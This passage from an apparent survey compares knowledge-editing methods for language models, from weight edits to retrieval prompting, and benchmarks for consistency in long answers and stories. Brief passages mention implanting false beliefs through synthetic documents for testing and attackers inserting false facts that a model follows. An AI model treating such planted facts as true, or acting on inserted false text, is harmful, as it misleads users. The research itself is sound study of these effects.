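| Both new | 9.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 51.9 |

When the entities and relations were familiar, PropMEND did as well as stating the fact in the prompt, even though the invented people were new. Its advantage over other weight edits shrank to 6.5 points when the entities and relations were both new.

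The scaled-up version used an auxiliary network about 20 times as large, trained on 30,000 cases instead of 4,000. It was almost perfect on familiar entities and relations, but no better than the smaller version when both were new. This suggests that the network had mostly learned to propagate edits to particular relations, such as a country's currency, rather than a general method. The language model itself could make many of the inferences, since it answered 52 percent of the hardest questions when the fact was in its prompt.

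The gain nevertheless came from training on consequences. In a version that edits fewer layers, replacing the dependent questions with rewordings of the fact cut accuracy on familiar material from 57 to 11 percent. The test is also easier than Messi's transfer in one way, because there were no earlier facts about Adam Jacobson and so no old answer for the model to return to.

### Cost, number of facts and damage

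The methods differ widely in how long an edit takes and how many facts one model has held in tests. The tests also used different models and hardware, so the times below are only a rough guide.

| Method | Cost of one edit | Facts edited in one model |
|---|---|---|
| JNO, Llama 3 8B | about 7 seconds, after building the list | 839 on RippleEdits, up to 10,000 on simpler tests |
| Synthetic documents, Llama 3.3 70B | 16 to 80 dollars for the documents, plus training | usually one |
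| PropMEND, Qwen2.5 1.5B | about 2 seconds, after training the editor | one |

Longer lists of consequences bring little benefit for JNO. Adding consequences two hops away raised logical generalization by only 0.6 points and increased the time per edit by about two-thirds. The computation needed for synthetic documents may be easier to reduce. Models began to adopt the new facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and repeating a smaller set worked nearly as well for plausible facts. Slocum and colleagues also put 20 false and 20 true facts into one Llama 3.1 8B model, but mainly to study its internal representations. PropMEND's main computational burden comes before the first edit, since its auxiliary network can be as large as the model it edits.

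JNO disturbs other answers less than AlphaEdit does. In a test with 200 edits from each dataset, the most likely next token on unrelated questions stayed the same 84 percent of the time with JNO and 71 percent with AlphaEdit on CounterFact. On ZsRE, an older set of factual questions, the figures were 77 and 32 percent. But JNO got more than a quarter of the relation specificity questions in RippleEdits wrong.

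PropMEND slightly improved the model's answers to simple questions about familiar real entities, such as the currency of the United States. For entities absent from its training, accuracy on such questions fell from 90 to 83 percent. It also tended to make longer answers worse.

A different side effect of training on many documents about one fact is that the model brings the fact up where it doesn't belong. One implanted fact was that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had easily won approval. A model trained on it might mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced this. So did starting each synthetic document with a special marker, which the model learned to associate with the topic. Even with both measures, the trained models raised the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

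## Supplying the edit in the prompt and working out its consequences

A model given a new fact in its prompt can often work out consequences that it misses after an edit to its weights, as the RippleEdits and PropMEND results showed.

The likely reason is that the model can access a fact in the prompt at more layers. ROME writes the fact into one layer, whereas a sentence in the prompt has hidden states at every layer, and attention can carry information from them to any later word. A model that writes out its reasoning can use the sentence again at each step. The sentence is also ordinary text, which the model learned to reason from in training. This explanation fits the experiments on hopping too late, although those studied unedited models and weight edits, not facts in prompts.

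The prompt has to contain the right facts, but a multi-hop question often doesn't name the entity whose fact has changed. "Which club does the winner of the 2023 Ballon d'Or play for?" depends on Messi's transfer without mentioning him, so a search for similar sentences may not find the stored edit.

### One question, step by step

The usual remedy is to split the question and search once for each step. MeLLo, which *MQuAKE* introduced in 2023 along with its test questions, set the pattern. It stores each edit as a sentence. The model writes a sub-question and answers it from its own knowledge. A search program then fetches the stored sentence closest in meaning to the sub-question, and the model judges whether that sentence contradicts its answer. If it does, the model replaces the answer before writing the next sub-question. With Messi's transfer in the store, the loop should run like this:

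| Sub-question | Model's own answer | Stored edit found | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2023 Ballon d'Or? | Lionel Messi | Messi plays for Inter Milan | Lionel Messi |
| Which club does Lionel Messi play for? | Inter Miami | Messi plays for Inter Milan | Inter Milan |

The search always returns an edit, so the model must also detect when that edit is irrelevant to the sub-question, as in the first row.

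MeLLo needs no training and no access to the weights. When the store held the edits for only one case, GPT-J with MeLLo correctly answered 38.9 percent of MQuAKE's questions about false edits, compared with 19.9 percent for ROME, the best of the weight-editing methods. GPT-3.5 with MeLLo reached 52.1 percent.

### Where the loop breaks

The search misses more edits as the store grows. It found every edit the question needed in 88.1 percent of cases when the store held one case, and in 59.7 percent when it held 3,000. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 52.1 to 30.9 percent. If all the correct answers came from cases where the search found every edit, the model got 59 percent of those cases right with the small store and 52 percent with the large one. Missed edits therefore explain most of the decline, but the model also failed in more than 40 percent of the cases where it had every edit it needed.

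Some of those failures begin when the model splits the question into the wrong sub-questions. If it follows its first sub-question with "Which country does Messi play for?", it will answer "Argentina", and no edit about his club will correct that answer. MeLLo relies on the model being edited to split the question, and small models do this unreliably.

An early mistake also changes every later sub-question. *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which country the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* comes from. The model names Mozart. The search returns a sentence about a different work, that Saint-Exupéry wrote *The Little Prince*, and the model wrongly treats it as contradicting that answer. It then asks where Saint-Exupéry came from and answers "France". If each step succeeds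 with probability *p* and nothing repairs a mistake, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, so a chain of four steps at 90 percent each succeeds about 66 percent of the time.

The faulty chain in this example still ends in a defensible answer, because Beaumarchais, who wrote the play behind Mozart's opera, was French. This happens in real tests too. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Deng, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result for MeLLo on GPT-3.5 in which 57 percent of final answers were right, but the intermediate steps matched the expected chain only 29 percent of the time.

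### Worked examples, graphs and trees

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RippleCOT*, put five worked examples in the prompt before the question, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer. In one, the new fact makes the actress Ellie Kemper a citizen of Croatia, and the reasoning goes from her to Croatia and then to its head of state, Zoran Milanović. Vicuna-7B answered 87 percent of MQuAKE's questions about false edits correctly with these examples, but only 20 percent with just an instruction to think step by step.

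By default, the method takes its examples from MQuAKE, favoring those most similar to the test question. Part of the gain may therefore come from showing the model close variants of that question. The 86 percent result with all 3,000 cases in the store is also suspiciously high, because with the 998 faulty labels in the original data, a method that found every relevant edit could score only about 67 percent. RippleCOT probably used the old labels, since MQuAKE corrected them in September 2024, shortly before RippleCOT appeared.

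Deng and colleagues' own method, CAPE-KG, handles conflicting edits. KEDKG, the method it builds on, stores all edits in one knowledge graph. If one test case moves the origin of K-pop to Turkey and another moves it to Germany, that graph can hold only one of them. CAPE-KG instead has a base graph of ordinary facts and a separate overlay for each case. A sub-question goes to the overlay if its subject or relation appears in that case's edits, and to the base graph otherwise. When a lookup fails, KEDKG queries the unedited model, which gives the old answer, whereas CAPE-KG first puts the relevant edit in the prompt.

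With all cases in the store, Llama 2 7B scored 78 percent with CAPE-KG, 48 percent with KEDKG and 17 percent with MeLLo. CAPE-KG also scored 78 percent with only one case in the store, which is expected because it uses only the overlay for the question's own case. This could suit a company that keeps different facts for different clients, but it doesn't suit news, since Messi's transfer should affect every question that depends on it. In a test on GPT-3.5 with all the edits, removing the separate graphs lowered accuracy only from 79 to 76 percent, while removing the new retrieval rules lowered it to 52 percent.

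MeLLo stores only the edits and relies on the model for every other fact. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EchoEdit*, also supply facts that the edit might affect. Their system works in four stages:

1. It takes the part of a knowledge graph within a few steps of the edited fact and adds related entities that the model names.
2. A language model writes a rule for which of these facts to update, add or remove, and the system applies it.
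3. A planner trained on a stronger model's output splits the question into sub-questions.
4. For each sub-question, the system gets one answer from the graph and another from the model with the edit in its prompt. A checker chooses between them if they differ. If neither is valid, the planner discards the sub-question and writes another.

With EchoEdit, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 69 percent of the questions in a revised version of MQuAKE, compared with 12 percent with MeLLo and 7 percent with AlphaEdit. On RippleEdits' popular subjects, the scores were 53, 26 and 8 percent. Removing EchoEdit's graph cut the MQuAKE score to 33 percent, but this also removed the outside facts, so the drop doesn't isolate the value of knowing which of those facts the edit affects. Removing only the rules is a better test of that, and it lowered the score by 17 points.

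The language model that writes the rules has to choose a deduction anchor, though EchoEdit doesn't describe the choice that way. In the published example, changing Barack Obama's birthplace from Kenya to Hawaii also changes his nationality and citizenship from Kenyan to American, although birthplace alone doesn't determine either.

Guo and colleagues try to stop early mistakes from spreading. Their method, Tree of Editing, generates three candidate sub-questions at each step, scores the results and continues from the best two. The final answer comes from the path with the highest average score. Language models also tend to favor their own answers over sentences that contradict them, so a small separate model compares each answer with the stored edit. The system keeps the original answer only if the small model classifies the two as unrelated.

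On Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy on MQuAKE's false edits to 53 percent, from 30 percent with MeLLo. The checker seems to matter at least as much as the tree. Accuracy fell to 42 percent when the tree was reduced to a chain like MeLLo's, with one sub-question at each step, and to 38 percent when Llama 3 8B replaced the separate checker. The separate checker judged 92 percent of conflicts correctly, compared with 78.5 percent for Llama. On GPT-4o, Tree of Editing scored 61 percent and MeLLo 45 percent. The tree makes answering two to three times slower on a single processor.

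The table gives each method's percentage accuracy on MQuAKE's false edits, next to MeLLo's score in the same study. The first two rows are for all cases in the store.

| Method | Model | MeLLo | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RippleCOT | Vicuna-7B | 10.2 | 85.7 |
| CAPE-KG | Vicuna-7B | 22.4 | 80.9 |
| EchoEdit | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.6 | 68.6 |
| Tree of Editing | Llama 3 8B | 30.4 | 53.1 |

MeLLo's score differs by a factor of two between the first two rows, although the model and the number of cases are the same. Each new method clearly outperforms MeLLo, but MeLLo's scores vary too much between studies to show which new method is best.

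Training can replace much of this machinery. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to pick out the relevant facts and reason from them in one pass, and the model reached 90 percent on multi-hop questions. However, they trained it on MQuAKE's false edits, and PokeMQA's collapse on unfamiliar cases is a good reason to test the model on other data.

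### Stored text against weight edits

Ren and colleagues made a simpler comparison, using the retrieval baseline SCR. As *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, SCR fetches the stored sentences most similar to the question and asks the model to choose the relevant one, or none. The model then answers with the chosen sentence in its prompt, without splitting the question into sub-questions.

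In a test with a long series of edits on the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SCR scored 45.26 percent on portability, compared with 7.62 percent for AlphaEdit and 4.36 percent for the unedited model. SCR did much better, but the model still got more than half of the dependent questions wrong. On direct questions about the edited facts, SCR scored 90 percent and AlphaEdit 46 percent.

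Combining SCR with AlphaEdit lowered portability. On Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 edits, SCR scored 46 percent alone and 30 percent when applied to a model that already had the AlphaEdit edits. The changes to the weights apparently made the model less able to use facts supplied in its prompt.

With 100 edits in the store, SCR took 1.67 seconds per question, compared with 0.83 for AlphaEdit. With 1,000 edits, SCR took 1.75 seconds. But AlphaEdit needed 14 seconds to make each edit, so it saves time overall only after the model has answered about 17 questions per edit.

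SCR also changes its answers to unrelated questions, which should stay the same. After the full series of edits, only 46 percent of these answers matched the unedited model's word for word, though some of the differences may be trivial changes of wording. AlphaEdit did far worse, with 1 percent matching. GRACE kept all of these answers identical, but it scored no better than the unedited model on portability.

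### Supplied facts that do not help

A model may fail to use a fact even when the prompt contains it. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TRACK to test this. It has 500 questions each on Wikidata chains, programming and mathematics, and each question requires four to five facts on average. They first asked each model about every fact separately, then added to the prompt any facts it got wrong. To pass, a model had to give the right answer and include every required fact in its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions passed without and with those facts in the prompt.

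| Model | Wikidata | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5 → 83.6 | 17.4 → 18.3 | 48.3 → 49.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 → 70.8 | 35.9 → 36.8 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

Llama's result is striking because a much smaller Qwen model used the same kind of help very well. Early failures in a chain also led to later ones. Averaged over all the models, 8 to 15 percent of the required facts, depending on the subject, were the first to go missing from the reasoning, and another 8 to 32 percent went missing after an earlier failure.

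Feng and colleagues conclude that supplying correct facts can make a model worse, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. When they simply added each question's missing facts to the prompt, no score fell by more than two points, which is within the margin of error. The large drops came with Qwen3's longer "thinking" mode. In that mode, Qwen3 1.7B's pass rate in mathematics fell to 7 percent, even though its share of right answers rose from 59 to 76 percent. Under the strict pass criterion, a correct solution fails if it leaves out one of the listed steps.

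The programming results are weak evidence about conflicts between old and new facts. OpenAI's o4-mini used all the required information in 77 percent of its programming answers but passed only 41 percent of the questions, so the main difficulty was evidently writing a working program. TRACK also counts a fact as missing whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. This includes facts the model never learned, for which it may have no old belief to overcome.

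Irrelevant facts are a clearer problem for small models. When the prompt contained the missing facts for all 500 Wikidata questions, Qwen3 1.7B's pass rate fell from 84 to 22 percent and Qwen3 8B's from 78 to 52, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 71. A capable model may therefore have less need for the search step that older methods rely on. With only the relevant facts in the store, Qwen3 4B passed 8 percent of the Wikidata questions using MeLLo, one of those methods, and 81 percent with the facts pasted into the prompt.

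### Retrieval when facts keep changing

A store of recent facts can also hide older ones that are still correct for their dates. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, collected dated changes from January 2024 to October 2025, such as changes in who was the richest person in the world, and tested models whose training data ended in 2023. The table gives the percentage of right answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

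| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One recent fact | Recent facts about several entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.7 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 35.1 | 71.2 | 10.2 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 17.0 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 61.0 |

Plain retrieval did very well on single recent facts but damaged answers about the past as badly as ROME did, and far more than fine-tuning did. The store contained only facts from 2024 onward, so a question about the richest person in March 2014 would retrieve facts from the wrong decade. GPT-4o did no better, falling from 61 to 10 percent on the older facts.

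Chronos, the researchers' own method, takes dates into account when it searches. It ranks each stored fact by

$$\text{score} = \alpha\, s + (1-\alpha)\, e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

where *s* is the fact's similarity to the question and Δ is the gap between the fact's date and the period the question asks about. α sets the balance between the two, and τ sets how quickly a fact loses relevance with distance in time. The model also writes down relevant events it remembers from before the store begins, and the system arranges everything on a timeline.

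Leaving out the remembered events cut GPT-4o's score on older facts from 64 to 6 percent. The old knowledge was therefore still in the weights, but the retrieved text kept the model from using it. This damage is easier to undo than ROME's because it disappears when the prompt changes.

### Does this count as editing?

*Knowledge Updating?* (2025), which introduced SCR, includes "No More Model Editing!" in its full title. Ren and colleagues are more cautious, treating SCR as a reference point outside weight editing and not as a direct competitor.

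The objection to calling this editing is that the model itself doesn't change. Its weights still store Inter Miami as Messi's club, so the system has to override that answer every time. If the search misses the edit, the old answer returns, as it does when KEDKG falls back on the unedited model. Feng and colleagues point out another weakness: a model that reliably follows supplied facts will also follow false ones that an attacker inserts.

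But weight edits don't reliably remove the old fact either, as the experiments on recovering it showed. *MQuAKE* describes weight edits as "hard coding" new facts without integrating them into what the model knows. A store also has practical advantages, since its owner can read, correct or delete an edit without changing anything else.

Storing an edit as text and adding it to the prompt counts as editing if the goal is to change the answers people get. It currently changes answers that depend on the edited fact much more reliably than weight edits do. But it leaves the weights unchanged, so a stored instruction to forget how to make a weapon doesn't remove that knowledge from an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without the instruction. Stored text is also inadequate for testers who want a model to treat an implanted belief as its own.

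## Checking long answers and stories for contradictions

Most tests of edited models score a name or a short phrase, but people more often want an article, a set of instructions or a story. In a longer text like these, a model might say in the first paragraph that Messi plays in Milan and in the fourth that he captains Inter Miami. The second statement would be a *consistency error*, a statement that cannot be true together with an earlier one in the same text. Short-answer tests can't detect these errors because they score only the first few words the model writes.

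### Edited models that write articles

*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) introduced LEME, a test in which an edited model writes two short articles separately. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, one article is about the tower and the other is about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. Each prompt lists properties to mention, such as the city and country, without giving their values. The researchers chose the second topic by searching Wikidata for the entity with the most links to the edit's subject and old object (here, the tower and Paris), so a contradiction between the two articles is fairly likely.

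The articles get ratings from 1 to 7 on several questions. *Edit consistency* measures how well they reflect the edit, and *factual consistency* measures how well they keep facts that were true before it. *Internal consistency* measures whether an article contradicts itself or the other article. Computer science students rated 72 articles, and GPT-4 then produced about 7,000 more ratings. The researchers used these to train a small model that scored the main experiment, which covered 300 edits. The table shows the small model's average ratings for Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model.

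| Method | Main article reflects the edit | Old facts kept, main article | Old facts kept, related article | The two articles agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| IKE (in-context) | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

ROME and MEMIT were the most reliable at making the article reflect the edit, but the articles also lost many other facts. Rosati and colleagues call this *factual drift* and conclude that these two methods cause it much more than the others. Results from a separate classifier, which compared the articles with individual true statements, support this conclusion. In the ratings, however, fine-tuning did about as badly.

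Some of this drift may be the edit propagating correctly. The properties in the Eiffel Tower prompt include the tower's country. This should become Italy after the edit, but an article that says so contradicts an old fact. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that drift can be desirable when an edit implies further changes. The Champ de Mars is harder to judge, since it could lose its landmark or move to Rome with the tower.

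Other cases are plainly damage. The researchers read 200 of the lowest-rated articles, including one that credited the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple. After an edit moved Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, the related article described her teacher as Polish too. After another edit gave the French writer Paul Guimard a Russian birthplace, the model wrote about a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s, while the related article still described the French writer. Because these were among the lowest-rated articles, they don't show how common such errors are.

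Scores on the usual short-answer tests barely predicted the long-form ratings. Their correlations with edit consistency were only 0.10 to 0.17, and those with factual and internal consistency were between −0.08 and 0.05. Rosati and colleagues conclude that LEME measures something the short tests miss. They are probably right, but noisy ratings would also produce low correlations. Agreement among the students was poor, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.35 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Most internal consistency ratings were also close to 7, which left little variation to predict.

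The edits were also easier than they look. In the part of LEME taken from CounterFact, only 18 percent of the edits to Llama 2 and 8 percent to GPT-J replaced a fact the model could already recall. The rest mostly added something new, so the model often had no old answer that could reappear partway through an article.

### Edits in step-by-step instructions

An edit can also affect a text that never states the edited fact. If someone in Beijing asks how to travel to Singapore, a model that hasn't been updated with Singapore's visa exemption for Chinese visitors will include a step about applying for a visa. *SCEDIT* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from "how" questions like this one. The answers, called scripts, have at most nine short steps.

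The researchers scored the edited models in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 wrote a script based on the old fact, and the researchers cut it off just before the old object appeared. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a script might end at "Buy a flight ticket to", and the model passes if it gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris". In the second, the edited model wrote a whole script, and GPT-4 rated how well the script fitted the new fact on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, from 2024.

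| Method | Edited fact itself (%) | Cut-off script (%) | Neighboring facts kept (%) | Whole script fits the new fact (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 98.8 | 8.4 | 2.97 |
| ROME | 99.95 | 90.2 | 75.7 | 4.32 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 58.9 | 92.1 | 3.67 |
| Fact in the prompt | 92.3 | 77.0 | 56.5 | 4.35 |

Fine-tuning scored almost perfectly on the cut-off scripts but failed at writing full ones. After an edit that made English the native language of the Dutch mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, the fine-tuned model wrote "English" over and over. ROME passed all the short tests for the same edit, but its script was about Arabic. Across the test set, the correlation between the cut-off score and the rating of the full script was only 0.17.

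GPT-4 also rated each script for consistency, but the instructions for this rating are too narrow. A script must get the lowest mark if it mentions both the old and new objects and it is unclear which one it relies on. A script that mentions only one of them, or neither, gets a 7, so the endless repetition of "English" would count as fully consistent, as would a script based entirely on the old fact.

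Three people rated a sample of 400 scripts on the same scale, and their agreement on consistency was slightly worse than chance, with an α of −0.09. Li, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the rating being subjective. Another possible reason is that nearly every script got a 7, in which case a few other ratings would be enough to produce such a low α.

### Contradictions in 10,000-word stories

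LEME's articles are only about a paragraph long, so neither test shows whether a model would keep to an edited fact throughout a long story. The story benchmarks described below do not show this either, because they all test unedited models. They measure how well a model keeps to facts that it made up or was given in its prompt.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words each. They collected stories and writing requests from seven public datasets and used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn them into four kinds of task. These are inventing a story from a minimal setup, continuing an opening, expanding an outline, and filling in the middle between a given beginning and ending. The benchmark sorts errors into 19 types across five categories.

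| Category | Types of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causes, abandoned plot elements | A box of donated books is labeled 1983, but the donation took place in the late 1970s |
| Characterization | memory, knowledge, changing skills, forgotten abilities | A man claims never to have seen a woman he spent time with earlier |
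| World-building | rules of the world, social norms, geography | A lady in Victorian London sends a message from her iPhone |
| Factual detail | appearance, names, quantities | A character's green eyes turn brown |
| Narrative style | perspective, tone, style | The narrator changes from "I" to "he" within a scene |

Some of these are not strictly consistency errors. A clue that never comes up again in the story is a flaw, but it doesn't contradict anything, and neither does a change of tone.

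An automatic judge, again o4-mini, checks each story in four steps:

1. It reads the story once for each category and extracts passages that might conflict.
2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, gives their positions and explains the conflict.
4. It puts the results into a standard format.

The main measure is *consistency error density*. For a story with *e* errors and *w* words, it is

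$$\text{CED} = \frac{e}{w/10{,}000}$$

and a model's score is the average over its stories. A 5,000-word story with one error therefore has a density of 2. However, Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, report that the released code counts the *types* of error present in a story. Five conflicting dates would then count as one error.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
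|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.53 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.30 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

These models are from 2025, except GPT-4o, which is the November 2024 version. GPT-4o had as few errors per story as GPT-5, but only because it wrote about an eighth of the requested length. Errors were most common in factual details and timelines, and most models did worst when they invented a story from a minimal setup.

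Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that most models still struggle with consistency, although their judge counted an average of less than one error per story for every system. They also rank the stories written for each prompt by *w*/(1 + *e*), where *w* is the number of words and *e* the number of errors. A 9,000-word story with one error scores 4,500 and ranks above a 4,000-word story with none. Because there are so few errors per story, this ranking mostly reflects length.

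#### Where the errors fall

For each contradiction, the researchers recorded where the story established the fact and where it contradicted it, as percentages of the story's length. Conflicting dates appeared on average 49 percent of the way through, about 30 percentage points after the original fact, or about 2,700 words later in a 9,000-word story. The gap was similar for geographical errors, at 31 points, but only about 5 points for changes of narrative perspective. Checking for errors in time and place therefore requires most of the story, while a few paragraphs are enough to catch a change in perspective.

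Of the seven error types with published averages, two occur on average between 40 and 60 percent of the way through a story and five occur earlier, although Li, Guo and colleagues describe errors as clustering mostly in that middle range. The early averages are surprising because a story accumulates facts as it goes on, so later passages have more to contradict. The judge may miss more of the late errors.

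Models were also less certain when writing the passages that contained errors. The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. In two Qwen3 models from 2025, average entropy was 12 and 19 percent higher in these passages than in the whole text. The researchers suggest using high entropy as a warning signal, but names, dates and numbers are hard to predict even when they are right, so a fairer baseline would be passages that repeat such details correctly.

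### Plot holes made on purpose

Nobody knows how many errors a generated story really contains, so it is hard to tell how many a judge has missed. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, avoid this problem by putting a known error into a story that people wrote. Their benchmark, FlawedFictions, treats a statement φ as a continuity error if the story's other statements, *F*, imply that it is false:

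$$F \setminus \{\phi\} \implies \neg\phi$$

The definition doesn't specify which of two conflicting statements is the mistake, such as when a character has green eyes in one chapter and brown eyes in another. In practice, the benchmarks treat the earlier statement as true, which amounts to using the opening of the story as a deduction anchor.

The procedure resembles an edit that reaches only part of a text:

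1. A language model divides the story into three acts and lists facts established in the first.
2. It rates how much each fact matters to the later plot, and the researchers keep those of moderate importance.
3. It rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false, including whatever else has to change. If a character's nationality changes, for example, his name may have to change too.
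4. A program joins the *original* first act to the *rewritten* second and third acts.
5. A model discards cases without a real contradiction, and at least three people check each of the rest.

The human checkers accepted about 70 percent of the cases that reached them. The benchmark has 207 altered stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words. A second set contains 200 fairy tales averaging about 2,700 words.

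In the table, "verdict" is the percentage of stories correctly judged to have or lack an error. "Located" also requires the reader to identify at least one sentence from each side of the contradiction.

| Reader | Short stories, verdict | Short stories, located | Longer stories, verdict | Longer stories, located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 38 | 53 | 16 |
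| GPT-4o, reasoning in steps | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| o1, medium effort | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| English students | 76 | 68 | not tested | not tested |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched nine undergraduates on the short stories, but on the longer ones it located errors less accurately than always answering "no error" would have. More reasoning did not reliably help. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high increased its reasoning from under 1,000 tokens to over 5,000, but its score for locating errors in short stories fell from 52 to 47 percent. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can detect.

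The students' mistakes were mostly overlooked details, whereas models flagged contradictions that weren't there. For example, they flagged a character's bluff or the magic in a fairy tale as an inconsistency, or miscounted the characters who were still alive.

Ahuja and colleagues then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check on its answers, to look for errors in modern retellings of classic tales. It flagged 14 percent of the originals, 27 percent of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53 percent of those by GPT-4o-mini. It also flagged summaries more often than the stories they summarized. In one story, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. The summary included the sleep and the chase but left out the waking, which created a contradiction.

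The benchmark treats the originals as error-free, but published fiction also contains errors. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, gave Dr. Watson's war wound two different locations. Some of the flagged originals may therefore have real plot holes.

### Checking each reply against a record of facts

A finished story is hard to check because the number of sentence pairs that might conflict grows with the square of its length. Another approach is to record established facts and compare each new passage with them. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with NCP-Bench, which turns 100 movie synopses into interactive stories. The tested model narrates, and another model plays one of the characters.

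Each story starts with a *fact ledger*, a list of what is true at the beginning and known to the player's character. It also has a list of commitments, such as a rule that the player must remain undercover until exposed. The player tries to break the story, for instance by claiming to have taken a key the day before when the narrator has just placed it inside a locked room. After every reply from the narrator, Gemini 2.5 Flash acts as an auditor:

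1. It lists the facts that the reply makes true or false.
2. It checks whether the reply conflicts with the ledger, breaks a commitment or ignores the player's action.
3. If it finds a conflict, it checks again, and a confirmed conflict ends the run.
4. Otherwise, it adds the new facts to the ledger and marks outdated ones as no longer true.

The last step is to distinguish changes from contradictions. A locked door can become unlocked if somebody uses the key, but it is a contradiction if a character walks through it while it is still locked.

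OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best of six models, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42 percent of the stories. The most common failure was contradicting the ledger, which happened in 40 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model. Only 3.5 percent of all runs reached the 100-turn limit without a conflict.

A model that lasts more turns isn't necessarily a better narrator. GPT-5.2 averaged 33 turns but covered only 10 percent of the planned plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 16 turns and covered 15 percent. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, lasted longer than four of the newer models. The benchmark counts turns rather than statements, so models that give short, cautious replies may have an advantage.

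The hostile player explains only part of the difficulty. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's average run grew from 22 turns to 46, but 56 percent of runs still contradicted the ledger, compared with 60 percent with the hostile player. Giving the same model a system that condenses its history into a structured memory cut broken commitments from 26 to 4 percent of runs. Factual contradictions hardly changed, and the share of runs in which the narrator ignored the player's action rose from 13 to 38 percent. Ma and colleagues suggest that the condensed memory lost the details of what the player had done.

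A single list of facts can also cause errors if it doesn't record who knows what. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) gives an example in which Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. If the list gives only the key's current place, the model may write that Leo goes straight to the book. NarraWorld, the paper's memory system, records facts about the world separately from each character's beliefs, so Leo first looks in the drawer. When GPT-5 wrote stories for part of ConStory-Bench, they had 0.19 errors per 10,000 words with NarraWorld and 0.39 to 1.13 with four other memory systems. NarraWorld has several other features, such as links from each plot to its individual events, so the separate beliefs may not be the main reason for the improvement.

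### Stories of 100,000 words

Wan and Chen tested whether a record of this kind can keep a novel-length story consistent. Their system, NstAgent, writes an outline, then one chapter at a time. Its record has three parts: the current state of each character, past events that the outline doesn't mention, and setups that later chapters must resolve, such as a planted clue. After each chapter, the model replaces the entries for characters whose situation has changed, adds new events and removes setups that have been resolved. It can also search, reread and correct earlier chapters.

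They compared it with a *rolling summary*, which the model rewrites after every chapter. Each rewrite can drop a detail that matters later or change an exact fact without anyone noticing. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words, this time counting every contradiction, not just the types.

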